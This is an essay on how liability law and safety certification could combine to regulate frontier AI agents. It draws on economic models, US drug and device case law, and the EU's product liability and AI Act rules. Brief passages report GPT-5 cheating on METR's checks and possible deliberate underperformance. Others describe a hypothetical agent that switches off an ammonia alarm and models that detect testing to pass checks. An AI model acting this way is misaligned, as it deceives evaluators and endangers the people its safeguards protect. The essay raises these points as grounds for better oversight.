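Testing is still useful. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out, from tests before deployment, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests hadn't proved that the models were dangerous, but Bengio and colleagues report that the doubt led the companies to release them with additional safeguards. METR's check of GPT-5 also caught many cases of cheating. Using AI to review the model's reasoning let METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though METR expected the method to need considerable work as models improved.

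In a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of every 100 new agents have a serious fault, and a check finds 12 of them without failing any sound agent. Of the 88 agents that pass, 8 are faulty, so the check reduces the share of faulty agents on the market from 20% to about 9%. That reduction would justify considerable expense. But because some faulty agents still pass, a pass would be a poor reason to tell someone injured by one of them that a verifier had established its safety.

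A check is therefore much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If the agent switches off an alarm, the verifier has found a definite fault, but it would learn rather little from 400 quiet nights, particularly if the agent could tell that the warehouse was simulated. At present, passing a check is too weak a basis for lowering a developer's liability for whatever a general-purpose agent might do.

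The evidence can be much better for a narrow safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. If the agent has no electronic connection to the ammonia alarm, an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the wiring, and the result holds until somebody changes the wiring.

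## Whether liability and certification replace or reinforce each other

An inspector can confirm that an agent has no connection to an ammonia alarm, but can hardly confirm that the engineers who trained it took its odd behaviour seriously. Their employer might make sure that they do if it has to pay for accidents. A law that uses both certification and liability should therefore prevent more accidents than a law that uses only one, provided the two affect different precautions. If they affect the same precautions, the second mostly adds cost. Economists have argued about this for decades, usually about pollution, medicines or toxic waste. They compare liability with regulation, meaning a safety standard that a company must meet before it can operate, which includes compulsory certification.

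### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two tools by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the people creating it could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives examples. Liability works well when a man cuts down a tree in his backyard and it hits the neighbour's garage, because he knew far more about the tree than any official, he can probably pay, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. It works badly for a chemical that causes cancer, because assessing the danger takes medical expertise, victims may not know what made them ill, and the total harm may exceed the company's assets.

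Frontier AI falls between the tree and the chemical. As supporters of strict liability point out, the developer usually knows most about its own model. But officials with access to classified intelligence may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon, or which power stations are easiest to attack. A regulator that receives incident reports from every company might also notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

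A rich developer could easily pay for one person's injuries, but not for a pandemic. Victims are more likely to sue if the developer hosts the model, because they can trace an accident to a hosted model more easily than to a downloaded copy.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than certification, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check every developer. The difference matters less for frontier AI, because few companies train the most capable models. If twenty of them each paid $5 million a year for audits, the total would be $100 million, which is small compared with the damage from the accidents that worry people. Cost would be a much stronger objection to certifying every start-up that adapts a model.

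### A safety standard with liability on top

Neither tool wins all four tests, so Shavell built a model of using them together. As in his formula for activity levels, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which extra care lowers by less and less, and *h* the harm. But *h* now differs between companies. Each company knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry. Society does best if each company minimises

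*x + p(x)h*

so the more dangerous companies should spend more. Under strict liability, a company with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The company spends too little if some victims don't sue or if the harm exceeds its assets. But a more dangerous company still spends more than a safer one, up to the point where the harm equals its assets.

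The regulator can't tell which companies are more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Without liability, its best choice is the level of safety spending that suits a company of average danger. Safer companies then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

When the law combines liability with a safety standard, each company spends the larger of the amount the standard requires and the amount that the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile. The regulator can then lower the standard, because the more dangerous companies will exceed it anyway and the safer ones will waste less money. In Shavell's example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 depending on the company, with all amounts equally likely. The best standard without liability is $86.12 of spending on care, but with liability it depends on how strong the threat of lawsuits is.

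| Assets of each company | Chance that victims sue | Best standard combined with liability | Companies that spend only the required amount | Better tool if the law uses only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 | Liability |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 | Liability |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them | Regulation |

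In the last row, lawsuits are such a weak threat that no company spends more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing. At the other extreme, if all victims sued and every company could pay in full, liability alone would produce the right amount of care and the best standard would be zero.

A certifier should therefore demand more of a developer with a liability shield than of one that victims can still sue. A standard written for California, where an audit doesn't protect a company from lawsuits, would probably be too low for Ohio's bill.

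Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't. In the first row's example, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if the regulator knows accidents will cause $10,000 more harm than companies expect. If it knows they will cause $10,000 less, it should set no standard, because the companies are already careful enough. He assumes the regulator can't tell companies what it knows, perhaps because the information is too technical. This assumption is doubtful for frontier developers, which employ leading specialists, though the regulator might have to withhold secret intelligence from them.

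### When a company can't predict the court

Shavell's model uses strict liability. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) studies negligence instead, and leaves out bankruptcy and victims who don't sue. In its model, a company must choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand. The paper first assumes that courts demand the right amount of care on average.

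Extra care then saves the developer money by preventing accidents it might have to pay for and by lowering the chance that a court will find it careless. The table gives an invented example in which the best amount to spend on care is $10 million. The percentages are the chance that a court would hold the developer liable after an accident.

| Spending on care | Average harm | Total cost to society | Developer's average cost if courts are very unpredictable | Developer's average cost if courts are fairly predictable |
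|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $26 million | $31 million | $19.3 million (55%) | $29.7 million (95%) |
| $10 million | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million (50%) | $20 million (50%) |
| $15 million | $18 million | $33 million | $23.1 million (45%) | $15.9 million (5%) |

If courts are very unpredictable, the developer spends only $5 million, because it has a fair chance of escaping liability whatever it does. If they are fairly predictable, it spends $15 million, because the extra spending makes it almost certain to win in court. Kolstad and colleagues show that companies may also do too little if they underestimate what courts will demand, or if the final steps toward ideal precautions are expensive.

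A regulator can correct the first problem with a low standard. Suppose it requires every developer to spend at least $5 million, and courts never accept less than the regulator does. A developer that spends $5 million now expects to lose every case, which raises its average cost to $31 million. If it spends $10 million, its chance of liability rises to 91%, so its average cost is $28.2 million. If it spends $15 million, its chance of liability rises to 82%, so its average cost is $29.7 million. It therefore chooses $10 million, although the regulator requires only half of that. But if courts are fairly predictable, the developer keeps spending $15 million. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a standard helps only when companies would otherwise take too little care.

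The low standard works only if courts continue to demand more than the regulator. If they treated compliance as proof of reasonable care, the developer would spend only $5 million. The regulator would then have to know the ideal amount and require all of it to get the right result.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the proof overlooks the possibility that courts demand more care in the cases where the harm is greatest. They fill this gap by assuming, among other things, that damages equal the average harm expected in advance. They consider this assumption mild, but it seems less so for AI, since a jury may well demand more care from a developer after a disaster.

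Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could be sure what courts would demand. The same is probably true of frontier AI, so negligence alone may leave developers too careless, and a compulsory minimum standard could help. This supports Ramakrishnan's combination of negligence and oversight, but it gives no reason to add certification to strict liability, because under strict liability a developer doesn't have to guess what a court will consider reasonable.

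### Rich and poor companies

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argues that Kolstad and colleagues can't explain why the law should use liability at all, because a regulator in their model could simply require the ideal amount of care. He also argues that Shavell's result depends on an error that courts could correct. If only half of all victims sue, a court can double the damages, so the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets.

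Schmitz proves that, once courts have made this correction, combining liability with a safety standard never does better than using the right one alone if all companies are equally rich. Liability gives the right incentive to every company that can afford the damages, so adding a standard would only make the less dangerous companies spend too much. If the companies are so poor that a high standard is worth this waste, liability no longer makes any of them do more than the standard requires.

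The result changes if some companies are rich and others poor. Schmitz shows that using both tools can then work better than using either alone, provided enough of the companies are poor. The standard controls the poor companies, which have little to lose in court, and liability makes some of the rich ones do more than it requires. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability.

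The AI industry fits this description, since Alphabet has far more to lose than a start-up. Schmitz adds that a regulator wouldn't need to combine liability with regulation if it were free to set standards according to a company's wealth. It would regulate poor companies and leave rich ones to the courts, though he admits that people might object to the unequal treatment. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite by giving its heaviest duties to developers with high revenue. That makes sense if rich companies build the most dangerous models, but those companies also have the most to fear from a lawsuit.

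Another reason to combine liability with safety regulation is that money can't make up for some injuries. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers victims who can limit their own exposure to a risk. If damages cover only part of the loss, as they do after a death, a negligence rule alone is inefficient, and the best policy may add a safety standard.

### Two developers and two precautions

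Shavell, Kolstad and Schmitz all treat care as a single quantity that an inspector can measure. In practice, a developer takes many precautions, and an inspector can see only some of them.

Suppose one developer makes an agent for warehouses and another makes an agent for power grids. Each has $800 million in assets, no insurance, and a 2% chance of an accident this year. An accident would cost $500 million if the warehouse agent caused it and $5 billion if the grid agent did, but a certifier can't tell which of the two is more dangerous.

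Precaution A is a separate program that blocks commands to safety equipment. It costs $10 million, cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and is easy for the certifier to check. Under precaution B, senior engineers investigate every odd thing the agent does in training. This costs $2 million and cuts the chance by another half a percentage point. The certifier can't require B, because it can't tell whether the engineers investigated seriously or just filled in a form.

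Under strict liability alone, the warehouse developer doesn't pay for A, because A costs $10 million and would save it an average of $5 million in damages. This is also the right choice for society. The grid developer doesn't pay for A either. A would prevent an average of $50 million in harm, but it would save the developer only $8 million, because the developer can't lose more than its $800 million. Both developers take B, which saves the warehouse developer $2.5 million and the grid developer $4 million.

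Under certification alone, both developers must take A. Neither takes B, because it would cost them money without saving them any. In the table, the gain is the average harm prevented minus the cost of the precautions.

| Rule | Gain at the warehouse developer | Gain at the grid developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | B: $0.5 million | B: $23 million | $23.5 million |
| Certification alone | A: –$5 million | A: $40 million | $35 million |
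| Both | A and B: –$4.5 million | A and B: $63 million | $58.5 million |
| Certification that removes liability | A: –$5 million | A: $40 million | $35 million |

If the certificate protects developers from lawsuits, both of them stop taking B and the total falls back to $35 million. Society loses $23.5 million, which is the entire gain from liability.

The two developers are equally rich and all their victims sue, so in Schmitz's model either liability or certification alone would be enough. Using both helps here because the certifier can't see B. If it could see B and required both precautions from both developers, certification alone would produce the whole $58.5 million.

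In this example, the gain from using both tools is exactly the sum of the separate gains, so they don't strictly reinforce each other. Even this result assumes that B works equally well whether or not the developer has taken A. Suppose that with A in place, B cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points. B would still prevent an average of $10 million in harm at the grid developer, but it would save the developer only $1.6 million. Neither developer would pay for B, so adding liability to certification would achieve nothing.

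Negligence could encourage a precaution that certifiers can't check as well as strict liability does, if a court could find out after an accident that the developer had skipped it. A court might, because it can question the engineers and study one failure in detail. But if the court can't detect the omission either, a developer that took the precautions certifiers can check will look careful and win. The case for strict liability over negligence is therefore strongest for precautions that nobody outside the company can ever check.

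### When one tool is redundant or harmful

Small changes to the example can make either tool useless. With more than $1 billion in assets, the grid developer would take A without being required to, and liability alone would produce the largest possible gain in this example, $63.5 million. Certification would then only force the warehouse developer to waste money. The table shows how some other changes affect the total gain.

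| Change to the example | Strict liability alone | Certification alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $23.5 million | $35 million | $58.5 million |
| Full insurance, with premiums that reflect both precautions | $63.5 million | $35 million | $58.5 million |
| The certifier can see B and knows which developer is which | $23.5 million | $63.5 million | $63.5 million |
| Precaution A doesn't work | $23.5 million | –$20 million | $3.5 million |
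| Victims can prove the cause 40% of the time, or 90% if the certifier requires good records | Nothing | $35 million | $58.5 million |

Insurance makes certification harmful in the second row because the grid developer now pays, through its premium, for the full $5 billion risk. This result holds only if the insurer can see more than the certifier. If the insurer covers the whole loss and can see only A, neither developer has a reason to take B, and the gain from insured liability falls to $40 million. Trout lists deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself, among insurers' tools against such carelessness. In this example, a deductible of more than $400 million, which both developers could afford, would make B worthwhile again.

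The well-informed certifier in the third row makes liability redundant only for precautions. Victims would still want compensation, and strict liability would still make a developer consider the remaining harm when deciding how many agents to rent out. A certifier that could tell the developers apart but couldn't see B would require A only from the grid developer, and would need liability to get B from either developer.

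If A doesn't work, the certifier has wasted $20 million, and the gain from B reduces that loss only if the certificate leaves liability in place. In this example, adding certification to strict liability is worthwhile as long as A cuts the risk by more than about 0.36 points, so the certifier can be quite wrong about A and still do some good.

The tools reinforce each other in the strict sense only in the last row. If victims can rarely prove what caused an accident, neither developer pays for B. If the certifier also requires developers to keep records of what their agents do, at little cost, and victims can obtain those records, B saves the warehouse developer $2.25 million and the grid developer $3.6 million, so both pay for it. This suggests that certification should cover record-keeping as well as safety, particularly for agents that act on other people's computers.

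Combining strict liability with certification can be worse than using either alone when an AI system has large benefits for outsiders. Suppose the warehouse agent earns its developer $13 million a year before safety costs and damages, and provides $20 million of benefits to other people for which the developer isn't paid. Under strict liability alone, the developer spends $2 million on B, pays an average of $7.5 million in damages and keeps $3.5 million. Under certification alone, it spends $10 million on A and keeps $3 million. Under both, its costs would be $14.5 million, more than the agent earns, so it withdraws the agent. Society loses at least $18 million a year compared with using either policy alone.

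A safe harbour would keep the warehouse agent on the market, but if it also covered the grid developer, society would lose the $23 million gain from B in the grid case. The safe harbour would then be worthwhile only if the warehouse agent's benefits that its developer isn't paid for exceeded $25 million. A certifier that could tell the two developers apart might instead excuse the warehouse developer from A.

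### What lawsuits can teach a certifier

The example covers a single year, but over time certifiers could learn from lawsuits what they should have required. Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that liability is especially useful before regulators know enough to write good rules. She compares AI with fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. When fracking was new, nobody could be sure what it would do to groundwater, and hasty rules might have protected bad methods. People who were harmed could sue, and regulators could learn from their cases. Similarly, certifiers could learn from a suit by the baker to test agents on ammonia systems.

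This is a slow way to learn about a technology that changes every few months, and it requires someone to get hurt first. Ramakrishnan expects fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating risks. That fear can also leave the certifier with less information. If legislators responded by barring the use of safety disclosures as evidence in court, they would have to make an exception for the records that victims need to prove what caused an accident.

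### Recent models of AI regulation

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles applied this kind of theory to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. When testing was cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best possible result, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm. In a later revision, they recommended combining testing with official approval instead, but conceded that this wouldn't guarantee an efficient outcome.

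In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues examine a tax equal to the harm that an AI system does to others. They find that it fails because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release of a system or require a trial in a sandbox, a limited setting where it can do little damage. After the trial, the regulator allows the release or withdraws the system. In their model, this procedure achieves the best possible result.

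Their point about beliefs also weakens the case for liability. Suppose the two developers are overconfident and think B would cut the risk by only 0.1 points instead of 0.5. They would expect it to save them $0.5 million and $0.8 million, so neither would spend $2 million on it. Strict liability would not lead them to adopt B until an accident changed their minds, while a certifier could still require A.

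But the sandbox is only as useful as the information it produces, and a model that can detect testing may pass despite a dangerous fault.

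## What a safety certificate should count for in court

Certifiers will sometimes approve an agent that later hurts someone, and a court must then decide how much the approval matters. If the baker's agent had a certificate, the developer would raise a compliance defence, arguing that meeting official safety rules should defeat the claim. The law could give the certificate any of five effects, listed from weakest to strongest.

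| Effect of the certificate | What the baker would have to prove | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harm and causation, under strict liability | The ARCH Act, for catastrophes |
| Evidence of care | Carelessness or a defect, with the certificate as evidence against her | Ordinary negligence law; the AI LEAD Act; California's final SB 813 |
| Presumption of care | Carelessness, with enough evidence to overcome the presumption | SB 813 as amended in April 2025; Minnesota's bill; Ohio's bill, in a much stronger form |
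| Strict liability becomes fault-based liability | Carelessness | Scherer's and Aguirre's safe harbours |
| The claim fails | Intentional misconduct, if she can sue at all | SB 813's March 2025 text |

Ramakrishnan's compulsory oversight would mostly produce evidence, which either side could use. Weil wouldn't let a certificate affect compensation, but a verifier's low estimate of the risk could reduce punitive damages under his formula. Ball's private governance scheme would defeat most claims over misuse but wouldn't affect claims over malfunctions.

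This ordering reflects how much a certificate changes the developer's legal position, which can differ from how well it protects the developer. Under Aguirre's statute, an approved safety case moves the developer from strict liability to ordinary negligence. Minnesota's developers already start from ordinary negligence, so a presumption that they took reasonable care changes less but leaves them better protected than developers under Aguirre's statute.

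### What an approval proves after an accident

American courts mostly treat compliance with an official standard as evidence in a company's favor, but a jury may still find the company careless, because such standards are usually minimums and may have been written without the hazard in mind. Violating a safety rule counts for much more. Under the 1998 Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses, whereas compliance is only one factor for the court to consider. This unequal treatment is reasonable because missing one safeguard can make a product dangerous, but having all the required ones doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

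The accident is also evidence that the agent was faulty. In the earlier hypothetical, 20 of every 100 agents are seriously faulty, and the check finds 12 of them and fails no sound ones. Suppose a faulty agent has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a sound one has a 0.5% chance.

| | Chance that an agent is faulty, before any accident | Chance that it is faulty, after an accident |
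|---|---|---|
| No check | 20% | 83% |
| Agent passed the check | 9% | 67% |

The 88 certified agents include 8 faulty ones, which together cause an average of 0.8 accidents a year, and 80 sound ones, which together cause 0.4. Faulty agents therefore cause two thirds of the accidents, even though they make up less than a tenth of the certified agents. A court should consider the certificate but not treat it as proof that the agent was safe.

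If the baker had to show only that a fault was more likely than not, 67% would be enough. It probably wouldn't meet the "clear and convincing" standard that Ohio's bill sets for proving misconduct. A strong presumption can therefore defeat a claim that is more likely right than wrong.

A careful developer can still release a faulty agent. A verifier that repeated the developer's trials and interviewed its engineers may have learned a good deal about how careful they were, and a jury should hear what it learned. The jury should also see the report behind the certificate, because a pass at AAL-1, which is based largely on the developer's own account, should count for much less than one at AAL-3.

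### Approved devices and approved drugs

American law has tried the stronger options on medical products. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) began when a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest device review. A 1976 statute forbids states to set device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that the duties a jury enforces in a tort case are such requirements, so the Riegels' claims failed. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's own requirements, if state law imposes the same duty.

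The ruling protects only some devices. Sharkey explains that the Court looked closely at how thorough the FDA's review had been. Full approval took the agency an average of 1,200 hours and ended in a finding of reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective. Most claims survive if the device came to market by a lighter route, which took about 20 hours and established only that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. What the agency established matters more than how many hours it spent. If last year's AI agent was dangerous, a certificate that compares a new agent with it is little evidence that the new one is safe.

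A year later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a method that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its warning label, but the Court let her keep the damages a jury had awarded. The clause about state requirements covers devices but not drugs. The company could also have strengthened its warning without the FDA's prior permission, so it could have satisfied both the agency and the jury. The maker of a fully approved device generally needs permission before making a change that affects safety.

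The difference exists because Congress wrote a protective clause for devices but not for drugs. It doesn't reflect the quality of the two checks, since new drugs usually go through more demanding trials than new devices do. In 2011 the Court rejected claims like Levine's against makers of generic drugs, because those makers must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it. Two patients with the same injury from the same drug may therefore have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or the generic version.

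A developer that hosts its own agent looks more like the company in *Wyeth*, because it can often add a safeguard within days. A certificate that forbade any change without the verifier's consent would strengthen the comparison with *Riegel*, but it would also delay urgent repairs. Legislators shouldn't accept that delay just to justify protection from lawsuits.

Some states went further than Congress on drugs. From 1996, Michigan barred nearly all claims against companies whose drugs had FDA approval, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. Its legislature repealed the rule in 2023. Texas presumes that an FDA-approved warning was adequate, but patients can rebut this in a few ways listed in the law.

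There seems to be no good evidence on whether *Riegel* made devices safer or brought more of them to patients. Fully approved devices tend to be the riskiest ones, so comparing them with other devices reveals little about the ruling's effects. Galasso and Luo's study of 45 device companies covers years before and after the ruling, but it measures what happened to companies that faced lawsuits, so it doesn't show what happened when courts stopped lawsuits.

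One case does show the harm to victims. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, because it could fracture. Federal courts relied on *Riegel* to dismiss patients' claims, although Medtronic later paid to settle many of them. The FDA had approved the wire as a supplement to an earlier approval. An AI certificate could create the same problem if the protection for an agent's first version automatically covered updates that a verifier had barely examined.

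### Sharkey's test

Sharkey proposes that the judge ask what the regulator considered. Under her "agency reference" model, a claim goes ahead if it rests on evidence of a risk that the FDA hadn't yet weighed, and fails if the jury would only be repeating the agency's judgement on the same evidence.

Sharkey bases her test on how people learn about a drug's risks. A trial may include a few thousand patients, but many more people take the drug after approval, including people unlike those in the trial. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Once the drug is on sale, the company usually hears about such problems first. Under Sharkey's test, the company can regain its protection from lawsuits by taking new evidence to the FDA, once the agency has considered it. If the company keeps quiet, it remains open to lawsuits.

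Lawsuits can then reveal risks the regulator missed, and the regulator's later decisions can limit further lawsuits. Sharkey thinks this exchange matters more for AI, because AI systems can change after approval. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for the changes they intend to make and how they will test them, so that they needn't apply again for each one. She expects the agency to check devices less before sale and monitor them more closely afterwards, and she would allow more lawsuits as that happens.

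The test gives different results for the baker depending on what the verifier knew about the agent's use of stray passwords.

| What happened before the leak | Sharkey's test | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier examined the behaviour and accepted the risk | The claim fails | The claim probably fails |
| The developer's engineers knew, but didn't tell the verifier | The claim goes ahead | She needs clear and convincing proof of the concealment and that it led to her injury |
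| Nobody knew until customers began using the agent | The claim goes ahead | The claim probably fails |

Sharkey's test is fairer to victims in the last two rows, though a claim that goes ahead can still lose. It also gives the developer a reason to report the memo. But a developer might send the verifier 50,000 pages of test records and later argue that the verifier had considered everything in them. Courts could prevent this by treating a risk as considered only if the verifier gave written reasons on it.

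A more basic difficulty is that she designed the test for a public agency that can refuse approval. A judge has less reason to defer to a private verifier that the developer chose and paid. And if the verifier had all the facts but was wrong, the baker gets nothing unless the law also creates a compensation fund.

The test also makes less sense under strict liability. It is meant to stop a jury from second-guessing the regulator's view that a product's benefits justify its risks, but a jury applying strict liability doesn't have to judge that. It can accept that the agency was right to allow the agent and still order the developer to pay the baker, just as a city can license a blasting company that then has to pay for broken windows. The best argument for letting a certificate defeat a claim therefore applies mainly to negligence and design-defect claims.

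### The European Union's product liability rules

In the European Union, a company that follows safety rules can still be liable for a defective product. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a correction in May changed the date from 9 December to 8 December.

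Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now clearly counts as a product. The recitals, or explanatory notes, add that this is true whether customers install a program or use it over the internet. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. This only partly settles a question that American courts are still arguing about, because information doesn't count as a product. A European chatbot company could still argue that the information in an answer, not the software, caused a user's injury.

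The victim doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, but she must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as the public is entitled to expect. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. To help with proof, courts must make several presumptions, which the developer can try to rebut.

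| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as the law requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
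| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she couldn't prove |

If the ammonia leak had happened in Europe, the baker could argue that switching off a safety alarm was an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that an agent's decision is less clear-cut than the recitals' example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If she first showed that her claim was plausible, she could then ask for the developer's test records. The court would limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, but a developer that withheld the engineer's memo would risk a presumption against it. If she still couldn't explain why the agent acted as it did, she might rely on the last row. The recitals specifically mention claims that would otherwise require a victim to explain the inner workings of an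 AI system.

This is stricter than Ramakrishnan's behavioral malfunction doctrine, which lets a developer win by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care. Reasonable care is not a defense under the directive, so the developer has to show that the agent wasn't defective or that something else caused the leak. The warehouse's stray password wouldn't reduce the baker's compensation, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

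The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it after the July break-in, and someone who lost their savings to AI fraud would have to rely on other law.

### The defences that remain

Courts take safety requirements into account when they decide whether a product was defective, so good test results would help the developer. But the certificate wouldn't be a separate defence, because a developer can't escape liability just by showing that it complied. It has a defence only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. For example, if a regulation had forced the developer to give its agent control over safety alarms, the developer might not have to pay.

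A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. That defence is much weaker for software that the manufacturer can still update. The manufacturer remains liable if an update causes the defect, or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. The developer of the baker's agent couldn't avoid liability by pointing out that the agent was safe when the verifier examined it in January.

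The defence that matters most for frontier AI frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to find the defect. The company's own ignorance isn't enough. For software that the manufacturer still controls, the relevant period continues after sale. If in June researchers publish a way to find the password problem, a developer that still controls its agent in December would find it hard to argue that the defect was undiscoverable then. The defence could still leave victims with nothing when a model does something new, which is where supporters of strict liability most want the developer to pay.

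Countries may remove this defence for particular categories of product if they can justify it in the public interest, and may keep older laws that already exclude it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts already differed in June on the defence, disclosure and damages for non-material harm.

On most other points, countries can't be stricter or more lenient than the directive. The directive also forbids national laws and contracts that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the victim. A European country therefore couldn't apply a presumption like Ohio's to these claims, or bar them because a verifier had approved the product.

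Each EU country has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026, and at least some will be late. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national adoption around New Year, so at least one country acted before Germany. Austria's justice ministry had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes progress in central and south-eastern Europe as uneven. The delay could hurt victims, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. A victim in Austria might have to rely on the old law or sue the state for being late.

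### What the AI Act's assessment is worth

The EU's nearest equivalent to a safety certificate comes from the AI Act. Before selling a "high-risk" system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration and gives the system the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the changes in advance.

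For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of power and water supplies, providers assess their own systems. Some biometric systems need an outside examiner, called a notified body. So do many medical devices and machines that contain AI, because they follow the existing procedures for those products. A court should give a notified body's examination some weight, but a provider's declaration about its own system adds little to what the provider would tell the court anyway.

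A breach of the Act could matter far more in court than a safety certificate. According to the recitals to the Product Liability Directive, a court should presume a defect if a high-risk system lacked logs that the law required. This gives developers a reason to keep the records that victims need. It also makes the strength of the safety rules matter to victims, because it is hard to show that a developer breached a vague requirement.

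The baker might not benefit, because a warehouse's refrigeration isn't obviously on the high-risk list unless the agent counts as a safety component of a machine. Her agent's underlying model, trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, would fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations generally have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They don't need a conformity assessment before release, so Europe has no official safety certificate for frontier models.

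The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On that timetable, the new liability rules would apply about a year before the first high-risk duties. Until those duties begin, victims can't use a breach of them to establish a defect.

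### Proposals for stricter European rules

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a regulation that would go beyond liability for defects and make the operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. An operator might be the business that runs the system or a company that controls it in the background, such as a provider of continuing technical support. The Commission would review the list of high-risk systems at least every six months. Operators would have to carry insurance, and compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm.

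Such limits are common in Europe, where strict-liability laws usually restrict the kinds or amounts of damages and a victim who wants more has to prove fault (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*). The baker's losses would have fallen well below the caps, but the caps would have made the rule a weak deterrent against the disasters that worry supporters of the ARCH Act.

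Under the proposal, an operator of high-risk AI couldn't escape liability by showing that it had been diligent, so a certificate would not have helped it. For all other AI, courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise, but if it had chosen a certified system, they would presume that it had chosen carefully. This is a sensible use of a certificate, because a warehouse can't test a frontier model, and relying on a competent verifier may be the most careful thing it can do. The developer knows much more about the model, so it has less excuse for relying on someone else's approval.

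The Commission didn't take up strict liability for operators. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that was based on fault. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a company's losses from a cyberattack, so still depend mostly on each country's own rules.

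In July 2025, the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini returned to strict liability in a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. He argued that the revised product liability directive would still leave victims with difficult and expensive cases about defects. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single company that victims could turn to first. An EU country could probably adopt something similar on its own, because the directive leaves room for liability that doesn't depend on a defect.
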